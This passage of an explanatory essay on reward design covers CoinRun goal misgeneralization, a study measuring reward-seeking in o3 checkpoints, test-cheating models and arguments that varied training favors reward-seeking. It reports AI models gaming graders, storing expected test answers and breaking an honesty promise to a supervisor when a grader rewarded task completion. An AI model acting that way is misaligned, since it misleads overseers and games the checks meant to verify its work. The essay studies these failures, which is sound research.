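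Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because keys are less sparse than opened chests. They did not test this explanation by changing how often the agent received reward. If the explanation is right, removing a bonus for keys from the reward does not prevent the agent from learning to value them.

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different wrong goals. PPO trains these two parts together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of each state. The critic gave its highest values to states at the wall where levels end, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor kept running right in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, moving away from the states the critic had rated highest.

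### Models that side with their grader

A language model can have information that a grader scores its work, so getting a high score can also become its goal. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In training, a reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers intend can behave identically, because the grader usually rewards the intended behavior.

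To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a world in which the grader and another party wanted opposite things. They trained two copies of the same model to predict this text. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no examples to imitate.

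The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership supported the law, and adopted the style.

The score compares how often the two copies show the behavior f:

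Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

R is the rate of the behavior, and logit R is log[R/(1 − R)]. A positive Δ means the model's behavior favors the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to change. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

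#### Results for o3

Højmark and colleagues then compared checkpoints from early and late in the o3 run. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style. Behavior changed little or not at all in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership.

In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

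| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it was given any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. The choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

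The method also detected the effect of training a model on exploits. Other researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to cheat on tests. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted that version's behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model. This fits the idea that a model rewarded for false passes learns to seek a pass.

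#### Limits

These results cover coding tasks and checkpoints without safety training. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and on some tasks the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but they can't rule out that some other difference favored one party. The test also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

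In a first attempt at replication on a different model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with the amount of reinforcement learning and with how much a model knows about its own situation, which might explain the difference. For now, the evidence that outcome rewards make models side with their graders comes mainly from one training run.

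### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Varying the levels taught the CoinRun agents to go for the coin because it moved the coin away from the end of the level, which separated the intended goal from the proxy. Varying the tasks cannot correct reward-seeking in the same way, because whatever the grader rewards is, by definition, rewarded in every training task.

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that nobody intended to reward if the habit is more common in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such habits with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. In its simplest form, the equation is

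change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the habit and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight that training gives the attempt. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts show the habit, and 20 attempts succeed, 10 of which show it. If successes get a weight of 1 and failures get 0, the covariance of w and z is 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.04. Dividing this by the average weight of 0.2 gives an increase of 0.2 in the habit's rate, from 30% to 50%. In CoinRun's original levels, going to the end had the same covariance with reward as going to the coin.

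*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several training setups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

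With a fixed amount of computation, adding environments reduces the practice a model gets in each one. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts. With ten environments, it gets 10,000 attempts at each and can learn what works there. With 10,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts at each. It can still use all 100,000 attempts to practice a strategy that applies everywhere, such as working out what the grader checks.

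*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay on the same question, presents a toy model of this competition. Each attempt either reasons about the reward or doesn't, and the model being trained gets better at both approaches with practice. The approach that succeeds more often becomes more common, but it loses its advantage if the other catches up.

A simplified numerical example shows why timing matters. Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and succeed 60% of the time, while ordinary attempts succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training scales each kind's share in proportion to its success rate, the odds of reward-seeking grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. If ordinary attempts reach a 60% success rate after ten rounds, reward-seeking stops spreading at about 6% of attempts. If they need forty rounds, it reaches about 94%.

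In the essay's model, training on more environments favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant.

The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at the task does not help the reward-seeking attempts at all and that every attempt falls cleanly into one of two categories. Its general argument also depends on facts that can't be derived mathematically, especially how well each strategy carries over between real training tasks. Understanding instructions and checking one's own work also help on every task, so a model that learns them would benefit from variety in the same way.

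### The reply from those who favor sparse rewards

None of these problems makes extra reward terms safer. A designer has to check only one test in a sparse reward, but five formulas and four relative weights in a reward with five terms.

A sparse reward is also simpler to repair. Suppose a coding model is rewarded only for passing tests, and its designer finds that it stores the expected answers. Adding new inputs that the model can't predict corrects the whole reward. If the reward also includes bonuses for comments and short functions, the designer has to check again that those bonuses don't outweigh the reward for working code.

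A single test can combine several measurements without adding terms to the reward. A grasping robot could earn 1 only if a camera shows the object in its hand and a force sensor registers the weight. If each check wrongly passes 5% of failed grasps and their errors are independent, both wrongly pass only 0.25% of failed grasps. Training weakens this protection, though, because it rewards the agent for finding failed grasps that pass both checks.

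The reply is strong when the agent exploits a test, but weaker when the problem is what the agent learns to pursue. In CoinRun, the reward needed no repair, and the fix was to change the levels. A better grader may even make the problem harder to see in a reward-seeking model, because if the grader always rewards what the developers want, the model behaves perfectly wherever a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues expect trouble where there is no grader, or where a flawed one can't check the work.

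### Would dense rewards have prevented these failures?

More frequent rewards can't help an agent distinguish between two goals if pursuing either would earn the same rewards. In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was at the end, so a dense reward for getting closer to the coin would have been essentially the same on every step as one for getting closer to the end.

Even a careful formula for valuing keys can fail in this way. A designer could use the number of useful keys as a potential, counting no more keys than there are chests left to open. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so this number always equals the number of keys held. Training would therefore be identical under this correct formula and the faulty one, which counts every key held.

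Dense feedback could still affect which goal a neural network learns. It might make the agent rely less on its own proxies, or it might strengthen the habit of running right by rewarding each step. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents only on the sparse reward, so their experiments don't show which effect occurs. A controlled test would train agents on the same levels, some with the coin reward alone and others with added potential-based shaping, and then move the coin.

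Whether extra feedback helps with a faulty test or sensor depends on whether it contains new information. A reward for the apparent distance between hand and object, measured with the same camera, would have been dense and just as easy to exploit. The robot did exploit OpenAI's fitted reward, which gave feedback along the way. A judge that reads a model's code could detect stored answers, but it could do this once at the end and reject the attempt, so the reward would still be sparse. Scoring every step also creates new exploits, as when models padded their solutions.

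Shaping could help indirectly by making genuine solutions more common early in training. In the earlier example, if shaping raised the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the share of exploits among rewarded attempts would fall from 91% to 9%. The exploit would still earn full reward, so training would still reinforce it if the model found it later.

A reader of *Physics of RL* suggests in a comment that reward-seeking probably arises when the reward depends only on the result, and proposes rewarding responses that stay on task. This is a reasonable guess, but Højmark and colleagues did not test it. They varied how much reinforcement learning the model had received and what it believed about its grader, not whether the grader scored results or steps. A model trained on step scores can also learn its grader's preferences, and it receives feedback more often.
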